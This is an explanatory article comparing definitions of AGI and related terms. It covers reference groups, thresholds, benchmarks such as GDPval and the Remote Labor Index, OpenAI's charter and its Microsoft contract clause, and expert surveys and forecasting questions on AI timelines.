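# Definitions of advanced AI compared: AGI, superintelligence, superhuman general-purpose AI and highly capable foundation models

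## What a definition of advanced AI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad abilities at or above some human level. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that exceeds humans in nearly all domains, usually by a wide margin. Several companies have said they intend to build AGI, and lawmakers have begun to put both terms into bills. Two less familiar terms partly overlap with these. Superhuman general-purpose AI (SGPAI) is general-purpose AI that does nearly all tasks as well as humans or better. A highly capable foundation model is a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many uses and performs strongly across a broad range of cognitive tasks. People use all four terms to compare AI with humans, but they often have different comparisons in mind, so two experts can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

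Take a system that writes better code than most professional programmers but cannot remember yesterday's conversation. Is it as capable as a human? A company with a well-described bug to fix might say yes, because the system would outdo most people it could hire. The same company would probably say no if it wanted someone to run a six-month project, since an employee who needed the whole briefing again each morning would not last the week. Neither answer rests on a mistake about the system. The phrase "as capable as a human" is incomplete, and a usable definition has to fix five settings:

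1. The reference group: the humans with whom the definition compares the AI, such as the median adult, a skilled professional, the best expert or all of humanity together.
2. Breadth: the range of tasks or domains over which the AI must reach the required level.
3. The performance threshold: how well the AI must do relative to the reference group, from matching it to greatly exceeding it.
4. The conditions: how much help the AI may have, what it may cost, how fast it must work and whether physical work counts.
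5. The method of checking: the test or measurement that would show whether a given system qualifies.

### Which humans, and where among them

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by researchers, describes AGI as a family of related concepts with different reference groups. Some of the definitions it collects compare AI with a typical human, some with a well-educated adult and some with the best human professionals. The choice of group greatly affects how demanding a definition is. Most adults cannot program, so a system could beat the median adult at coding and still be a poor programmer. A definition that requires AI to match the top expert in every field demands more than any human has achieved, since nobody is the best expert in law, surgery and number theory at once.

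*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes giving the same tests to an AI system and a large sample of people, then calculating the percentage of people the system outperforms. A system that beats 990 people out of 1,000 is at the 99th percentile. The percentile depends on who is in the sample. If one adult in twenty could program, a system that coded better than every non-programmer but worse than every programmer would be at the 95th percentile of adults. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They add that even a result at the 99th percentile of such a sample would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability.

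### Breadth and jagged performance

Definitions usually express breadth with a word such as "most" or "nearly all". OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", but Sarma and colleagues point out that this doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means. One could count job titles, hours worked or wages paid, and each might give a different answer.

AI performance is uneven, far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. These weaknesses change quickly, and the list dates from February 2026. A definition therefore has to specify whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in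 another. A system that scores 100 on nine abilities and zero on memory averages 90, so it passes a definition that uses the average but fails one that requires every ability. Burnell and colleagues lean towards requiring every ability, because they think a system below the human median on even one of ten broad abilities is likely to struggle in at least some real-world settings.

That rule is stricter than it seems, because an AI that reached the human median on every ability would be doing something most people cannot. Half of all people score above the median on any one ability. If ten abilities were statistically independent, only one person in 1,024 (one half to the tenth power) would score above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, which raises the share, but if scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of abilities, it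 would still be only one in eleven.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists as an open question whether jaggedness is a fundamental property of AI or an artifact of comparing AI with humans. Human abilities would also look jagged if they were compared with a pocket calculator's.

### The threshold and the conditions

A definition of advanced AI has to specify how well a system must perform compared with humans. The threshold could be matching a human, beating one, or beating all humans by a wide margin, which is roughly where the philosopher Nick Bostrom put superintelligence. The definition also has to specify how often the system must succeed, because the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task, especially a complex one with many steps. Without a success rate, "can do the task" might mean once in ten attempts or every time.

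Whether a system counts as advanced AI can depend on its cost and speed as well as its abilities. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas, includes a definition of human-level AI with two readings: AI that can reproduce what a human does at any cost and speed, or AI that can replace a human because it is as cheap and works in the same situations. A system that needs a data centre and a month to write a letter qualifies under the first reading but not the second. Burnell and colleagues give the more ordinary example of two systems, one that fixes a bug in one minute and another that takes six hours.

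A definition also has to specify how autonomous the system must be and whether it must do physical work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reserves the term in its overview *AGI* for AI that can do "the vast majority of non-physical work" as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects that last for months. A system could meet this definition without being able to do physical tasks such as lifting a box, but presumably not if it needed a human to break projects into short pieces.

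A definition also has to specify what counts as "the AI". A model is the trained network itself, while a system combines one or more models with other software. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The software around a model, including its tools, memory and instructions, is called its harness.

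Whether an AI programmer remembers yesterday's work depends on the harness. Many models learn only during training or from the text in front of them, so on their own they retain nothing from the day before. If the harness saves notes and searches them the next morning, the same model can continue the work. Researchers disagree about whether that fixes the weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test how well the whole system keeps track of information, whatever the mechanism. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, treats reliance on retrieval from an outside store as a "capability contortion", a workaround that uses a strength to mask a weakness and creates a brittle illusion of generality.

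Testing the whole system and testing the model alone both have drawbacks. Burnell and colleagues, who favor the whole system, concede that this makes a model more or less intelligent depending on its harness, much as if a person became cleverer on picking up a calculator. It also makes test results harder to interpret, because a system that can search the internet during a history quiz shows its skill at searching rather than its memory. Their partial remedy is to give the human participants the same tools. Testing the model alone avoids these problems, but nobody uses the model that way, and developers often do not disclose enough to separate it from the rest of the system. The whole system seems the right thing to test for someone paying to have work done, but it may be the wrong one for a scientist who wants to know what the network has learned.

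### Benchmarks and training compute

The usual way to check is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score can establish human-level performance only if people from the reference group also take the test under the same conditions. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score near the maximum and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Test questions can also leak into the training data, so a high score may reflect recall. Private test sets reduce leakage, but benchmark results still often overstate a system's practical usefulness because real tasks are messier than test items, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap".

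Many laws use training compute rather than tests of ability. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. At 10^15 operations a second, one chip would need about 3,200 years to reach that number, and 100,000 chips would need a little under twelve days.

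Compute appeals to regulators because developers can count it before anyone has tested the model. But it is only a proxy for ability, and possibly a worsening one, since developers now get much of their improvement from refining models after initial training and letting them compute for longer before they answer. Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI describes an earlier threshold that quickly became outdated. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed number of operations per second, and the government had to update the figure six times within a decade as ordinary computers overtook it.

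### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper written for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. It argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can pick up general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations", such as running a mine, piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble the brain.

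Gubrud's definition clearly specifies breadth but barely specifies the reference group, since it leaves open whose brain is meant, and it includes no test. Gubrud also doubted that AI would ever match human level exactly. He thought a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability from the start, because it would not tire, would have direct access to databases and fast calculation, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. When Burnell and colleagues quote the definition in 2026, they omit the words "industrial or military", which indicate the setting for which Gubrud wrote it.

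The term spread through the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its working title was "Real AI". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that this title was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper, and Goertzel learned of it only later. In the MIRI interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel said that Gubrud had used the term "in passing". Goertzel dates Legg's suggestion to "2002 or so" and the book to 2005, while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, give 2001 and 2007.

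The book's own definition requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was made. Although the book popularised the term, its definition does not compare the system with humans, so it lacks the first two settings of most later definitions, a group of people and a list of things they can do. Goertzel was also uneasy about the word "general", because every real intelligence is better at some problems than at others.

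### Four kinds of definition

Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI lists 69 terms for advanced AI and 101 definitions of them. Maas asks what each definition is for rather than which one is correct. A definition for building AI sets a research goal, one for studying AI should help researchers trace its effects on society, and one for regulating AI has to be usable in law. The review then sorts the definitions into four kinds.

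| Kind of definition | What it describes | Examples | Purpose it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | What the AI is like: human-like, general, autonomous | Strong AI, AGI | Building |
| Pathway | How developers get there | Whole-brain emulation, frontier model (by compute) | Building |
| Societal impact | How much it changes the world | Transformative AI | Studying |
| Dangerous capability | Which critical things it can do or enable | High-level machine intelligence, frontier model (by dangerous capability) | Regulating, also studying |

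AGI, superintelligence, superhuman general-purpose AI and highly capable foundation models all belong to the first kind. Maas lists AGI under general-purpose AI of human-level performance and the other three under performance beyond the human level. Placing highly capable foundation models in the second group is debatable, because their definition accepts performance that only matches a human's. The kinds also overlap, since Maas files some variants of both AGI and superintelligence under societal impact.

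Definitions by form do not depend on how a system is built, so new techniques do not make them obsolete. Their weakness, in Maas's account, is that traits such as generality and human-likeness are hard to measure, and researchers have not agreed on tests for them. Maas also argues that form can be the wrong basis for a law, because serious harm may come from a system that is not general. Sarma and colleagues likewise expect that dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI, however it is defined. For example, an AI programmer that remembers nothing from the previous day might fail every test of generality and still be very good at breaking into computers.

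## OpenAI's definition of AGI and its contract with Microsoft

OpenAI published a charter in April 2018 explaining how it would pursue its mission. The charter uses "AGI" to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". One of its promises depends on this definition. If a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's aims came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping, typically once the project had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years.

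OpenAI also describes AGI more loosely in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy. The charter's wording is more precise, but every part of it is open to interpretation.

### What each word requires

"Highly autonomous" means that the AI does the work without someone steering it. The charter doesn't specify for how long, or whether a person may check the result. A lawyer who has to break a case into fifty instructions is still doing much of the work, even if the AI carries out each one better than the lawyer would. The plural "systems" also leaves room for a collection of several hundred narrow programs, such as one for tax returns and another for X-rays, that might together outperform humans at most work although none of them would be general.

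The charter's phrase "outperform humans" is stricter than matching them, but the charter doesn't specify which humans. For paid work, the natural comparison is probably with people who do it for a living, such as bookkeepers for bookkeeping, rather than with the median adult. It is also unclear whether a lower price can count as outperforming someone. Many publishers would prefer an AI that designs slightly worse book covers for a thousandth of the fee.

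"Most" in OpenAI's charter presumably means more than half. That is a much lower bar than in surveys of AI researchers, where high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But the charter gives no unit, so "most" could mean more than half of all tasks, jobs or wages.

OpenAI's charter doesn't limit "economically valuable work" to non-physical work, as METR's definition does, so the phrase appears to include plumbing and nursing, though OpenAI may have meant to exclude them. The phrase also leaves unclear whether unpaid work counts. For example, nursery staff are paid to look after toddlers, while parents do much the same work at home for nothing.

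The definition is loose enough that people can disagree widely about whether a given system is AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) reports that Elon Musk claimed in legal filings against OpenAI that GPT-4 and two related models, all released by 2024, had already achieved a form of AGI.

### How the unit of counting changes the answer

Imagine an economy of 100 workers in three occupations, each made up of ten tasks. The numbers are invented.

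| Occupation | Workers | Yearly wage each | Tasks in the job | Tasks the AI does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 30 | $150,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Managers | 20 | $80,000 | 10 | 8 |
| Care workers | 50 | $40,000 | 10 | 3 |

The AI is AGI if work is counted by tasks, because it outperforms humans at 21 of the 30 tasks, or 70%. It is not AGI if work is counted by jobs, because it outperforms only the 30 analysts at their whole job, and they are 30% of the workforce. It is AGI if work is measured by wages, because the analysts earn $4.5 million of the $8.1 million total, or 56%.

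Now suppose that physical work doesn't count, and that the seven tasks at which care workers still beat the AI are all physical. If we exclude care workers altogether, the AI outperforms 30 of the remaining 50 workers at their whole job, so it also passes when we count by jobs. If we exclude only their physical tasks, care work is reduced to three tasks, perhaps paperwork, and the AI does all of them better. It then passes with 80 jobs out of 100, including those of the 50 care workers, even though it could not replace any of them.

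### The clause in the Microsoft contract

This vagueness mattered more once a contract depended on the term "AGI". When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement through the companies' later announcements. In essence, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain if AGI was declared early, while Microsoft would benefit from a delay. With only the charter to go by, each could have argued its side in good faith.

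The best-known attempt to settle what counts as AGI is public only through press reports. In December 2024, The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had distributed to its investors. According to the report, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim. Those profits were about $100 billion, according to the documents.

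A profit threshold seems a poor definition of AGI, although it may have been a sensible contract term. A system that could only design medicines might earn $100 billion, while one that could do every job in the economy might earn almost nothing if three rivals had equally good systems and competed on price. The threshold is also harder to check than it looks. The reported wording refers to an ability to generate profit, so somebody would have to forecast the profit. Fletcher and Khan instead treat the threshold as a requirement to make the profit, and ask how anyone would decide which profits the AI had generated. They also argue that such a threshold changes incentives even when the technology stays the same, and may reward the companies for postponing AGI or staying vague about what their systems can do.

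In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and remain the exclusive cloud provider for OpenAI's API, until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The passages Willison quotes do not include the standard the panel would apply.

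On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly stated that "the contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same. That passage did not give the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether it still included the $100 billion figure.

The clause seems to have ended two months later. On April 27 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but up to a total cap. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. It would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, so the end of the clause is an inference from the phrase about technology progress, though the phrase is hard to read any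 other way. Willison and the news site The Verge both drew the same inference that day.

OpenAI also published a new set of principles that week, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) noted that they put less weight on AGI than the charter had. OpenAI still used the term in September 2026, when its president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing on a new model with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026). By then, the revenue share no longer depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

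### Grading AI against paid work

Two benchmarks come fairly close to testing the charter's wording. OpenAI made one of them, GDPval, which is named after gross domestic product. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) presents it as part of the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI made the other, the Remote Labor Index. The best scores on the two benchmarks have always been far apart.

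| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | A task written by a professional | A whole project, usually one a freelancer had already done |
| Average time for a human | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Best score at release, autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Best score in the latest published results | 84.9% (April 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
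| Score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they are the ones with the largest total wages among those where at least 60% of tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a medical equipment buyer. For each task, another expert in the occupation compares the AI's work with a human professional's, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or calls it a tie. The published scores are based on 220 of the tasks.

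The usual headline figure combines wins and ties, so it measures how often a model at least matches professionals, not how often it outperforms them. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, report that one setting of GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, won 50% of comparisons and tied 21%. It therefore matched or beat the professionals on most tasks, but did not outperform them on most. The score also depends on the graders' taste, since two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71% of the time.

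The latest official GDPval figures are in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, which puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3%, not far behind GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the model Brockman was presenting, reports many results but no GDPval score.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* by buying samples of work that freelancers had already done. The final set has 240 projects, for which the freelancers had charged an average of $632.60 per project, though half cost $200 or less. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's, such that "a reasonable client" would accept it. A project counts as a success only if all of it passes.

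The July results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects, about twice as many as the company's Opus 4.8. Evaluators have to check the work carefully because failures can be easy to miss. Asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, alongside a malformed 3D model, and an evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice the problem. When the Center tried an AI judge instead, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human evaluators passed.

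GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval but 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Most of this gap probably comes from the different kinds of work in the two tests. Brand and Burnham found that GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, which current models do well. The Remote Labor Index leans towards multimedia because its makers left out projects that evaluators could not easily judge in a web viewer, including back-end programming. Its projects were also real commissions, while experts devised GDPval's tasks for the test. On Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, the most common reason for failure is poor quality, such as childlike drawings, followed by incomplete work, such as truncated videos.

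Brand and Burnham thought the projects' length, about four times that of GDPval's tasks, was part of the reason. But the Center for AI Safety later found that models did no worse on the projects that had taken humans longest. The models finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

The harness also accounts for some of the gap. In the first Remote Labor Index runs, models had one hour and little of the relevant software. By July 2026, a model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI to criticise its drafts. But Brand and Burnham report that one of Anthropic's models scored only about 4% after the first round of improvements, so a poor harness cannot explain most of the gap.

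Neither benchmark could show that a system meets the charter's definition. Both leave out physical work and anything that requires talking to people. GDPval covers 44 of the 831 occupations in the US wage data its makers used. It also barely tests autonomy, because each request contains all the background the AI needs, whereas an employee often has to find out what the job is. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of that background, the results got worse. Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores on such tests would not mean AI could take over whole professions. They expect people in those jobs to spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

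### Arguments for and against an economic definition

The case for defining AGI by work is that work is observable. People already pay for work and judge its quality, so a test can use their standards instead of a theory of intelligence. Wage statistics show how much of each kind of work there is. The definition also addresses whether a machine could do a person's job, which is what many people want to know when they ask about AGI.

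Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a test that uses these advantages. Fletcher and Khan describe it as an "Economic Turing Test". An AI agent passes for a job if it does the work and the employer then hires it without knowing it is an AI. Once AI can pass for 50% of jobs, weighted by the money in them, Mann would call it transformative AI, a term he prefers to AGI. This threshold defines "most", and the imaginary AI above would pass with its 56% of wages.

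The main objection is that economic measures depend on markets as well as ability. Suppose the imaginary AI goes on sale and competition from it cuts the analysts' pay from $150,000 to $100,000, so their share of all wages falls from 56% to 45%. The AI has the same abilities as before, but it no longer outperforms humans at most work by wages, because it was so good at the analysts' job that it drove down their pay. Something like this may already be happening on a small scale. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand for freelance work is shifting as AI use grows.

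Measures of economic effect can also lag far behind what the technology can do. METR distinguishes them from definitions by capability, and gives as examples the $100 billion in profits and a world economy growing by 10% a year. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because rules, habits and procedures had to change first. They therefore chose to test ability directly. An AI could be a better doctor than any human and have no effect on health spending for years if the law required a human signature on every prescription.

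Benchmark designers also have to decide which work is valuable enough to test. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that tasks should not be chosen by their share of GDP, because the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from the few fields that can make the most of AI. Their benchmark covers fields including chip design, quantitative trading and materials science, and omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12% on it, whereas the GDPval figure is 84.9%, though both benchmarks test economically valuable work.

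These objections apply most strongly to the profit threshold, which measured only a market outcome. They apply less to the charter, since "outperform" refers to ability and prices affect only which work counts and how it is weighted. A partial solution would be to fix the list of jobs and their wages at a given date, as statisticians fix a basket of goods to measure inflation. Mazeika and colleagues do this on a small scale when they track how much AI lowers the cost of completing the same 240 projects. But a fixed list goes out of date. A list from 2018, when OpenAI wrote its definition, would include almost none of the checking of AI output that Brand and Burnham expect to fill more of the working day.

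## Definitions used in expert surveys and forecasts

Expert forecasts of when AGI will arrive can differ by decades depending on how the question defines it. The clearest evidence comes from the surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run since 2016. The surveys include questions about two milestones that look almost equivalent, yet researchers give very different forecasts for them.

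### Every task or every occupation

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when machines, without human help, can do every task "better and more cheaply" than people who do it for a living. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. For both milestones, respondents had to ignore anything for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as being accepted on a jury. They also had to "think feasibility, not adoption", so machines that could replace every surgeon would count even if no hospital bought them.

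The 2023 survey went to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 of them responded, or 15% of those with a working email address. Each person answered a random selection of the questions, and 1,714 gave forecasts for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. Because of this random assignment, the two groups should have had similar views about AI, so a large gap between their answers must come mainly from differences between the questions.

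In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached a 50% probability in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and in 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL). The original survey of 352 researchers, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also found a gap between the two.

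| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates are in the wrong order. If a job consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every job, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. FAOL's definition is even slightly easier to meet, since it requires only that the machines "could be built".

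The gap also appears in the raw answers, so the averaging did not create it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that, when asked for the chance of each milestone within 20 years, the median respondent gave 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked, even when the definition stays the same. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within certain numbers of years. For HLMI, answers in the first format implied a 50% chance within 17 years, while answers in the second implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

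### Why the two dates differ

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences besides the definitions. One is that only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". That assumption probably explains little of the gap. If it explained all of it, researchers would have to believe that science had at most a one-in-fifteen chance of avoiding such disruption for the next 20 years, because 2% is a fifteenth of 30%.

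The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, people had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and the most common suggestions were computer and mathematical jobs. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for automating all jobs.

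Respondents may also have read the two questions differently. An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), suggests that they may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". They may also have given the date when employers would actually replace everyone, despite the instruction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly suggests in *AI Impacts Survey* that people may expect humans to bar AI from at least one job, which would be enough to prevent full automation. These explanations are all guesses, but a survey that asked about FAOL without listing jobs first would at least show how much the order matters.

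The earlier date gets most of the attention. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Adamczewski would rather publish one figure, and gets 2073 by pooling the answers with equal weight and using medians. Pooling makes sense only if the two questions mean the same thing, because otherwise 2073 isn't a forecast of either milestone.

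Newer figures have been slow to appear. In July 2025 Katja Grace wrote that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon", in reply to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). But in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. Its forecasts are therefore best read as researchers' views in the year GPT-4 came out.

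### Similar names with different thresholds

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, also uses the initials HLMI, but for human-level machine intelligence. Machines reach it when they can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The economically relevant tasks are those in O\*NET, a US database of occupations. Unlike the Grace version, this HLMI could arrive while nearly one task in ten was still beyond any machine.

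An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom set an even lower bar, requiring machines only to match a typical human in most professions. Sarma and colleagues use this definition for HLMI and attach the 2047 date to it, although the respondents who produced that date were asked about every task. They also write that FAOL requires economic deployment, which that survey told respondents to disregard. If a review about forecasting AGI can mix up the definitions, readers who have seen only the dates in a news story have little chance of getting them right.

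A newer panel tried to be more exact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025.
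- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition specifies nearly everything that OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" leaves open. It also allows AI to be more expensive than people, whereas HLMI requires it to be cheaper. However, a footnote to the same article describes the target as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

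The experts' median date was 2050, and that of superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, was 2047. Both dates assume that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. Taken at face value, the experts' answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and the chance does not reach 50% until the late 2050s or so.

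### Metaculus's two tests for AGI

The forecasting website Metaculus uses specific tests instead of words like "most". Two of its questions, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and Metaculus' harder *When will the first general AI system be devised*, each require a single unified system to pass four tests.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
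| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on a robust Winograd schema test | Score at least 75% in every subject of a broad question set, and 90% on average |
| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions |

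In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. In an adversarial Turing test, the judges ask questions chosen to expose the machine. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that most people resolve easily. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" refers to the trophy.

People disagree about whether AI has already passed most of the weaker set. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (February 2026) reported a claim by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that only the Atari game was left. Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. But the question requires one system to do everything. This may be a technicality, since a newer model could presumably repeat what the older ones did. The limit on SAT exams is a bigger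 problem, because a model trained on much of the internet has very probably seen more than ten of them, so on a literal reading it fails whatever its score.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four because it was the only one with an opponent. The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, no longer takes place, so nobody can show that the test has been passed by winning its silver medal. Metaculus resolved as "ambiguous" a question about when the prize would award a silver medal. Another Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, closed to new forecasts and then awaited a ruling.

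In late October 2025, while both questions were open, forecasters on the site expected weakly general AI in October 2027 and general AI in June 2033, a gap of more than five years. The estimate for general AI was still February 2033 at one point in 2026, but by November of that year it had moved to April 2030.

Passing the harder set would not show that a system could do a job, because none of the tests lasts longer than an afternoon or so. Sarma and colleagues argue that any question a website can resolve has to be narrower than most people's idea of AGI. Because narrower targets are easier to meet, they expect such questions to produce earlier dates than surveys do. The criteria may also push dates later, because a system that could do all the office work in the world would not count until it had also built the model car, and its makers may see no reason to try.

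### Transformative AI and top-expert-dominating AI

Some forecasters define advanced AI by its effect on the world rather than by comparison with human performance. Transformative AI, a term from the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. To make this measurable, forecasters often use a threshold such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. The definition has no reference group or list of tasks. As with a profit threshold, whether AI meets it depends on how people use the AI as well as on what the AI can do.

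Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasts of "AGI" often treat as one: a capability first exists, people put it into wide use, and it measurably changes society. The delays between them can be long. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity in American manufacturing. AI may spread faster, because software needs no new wiring and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Even so, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

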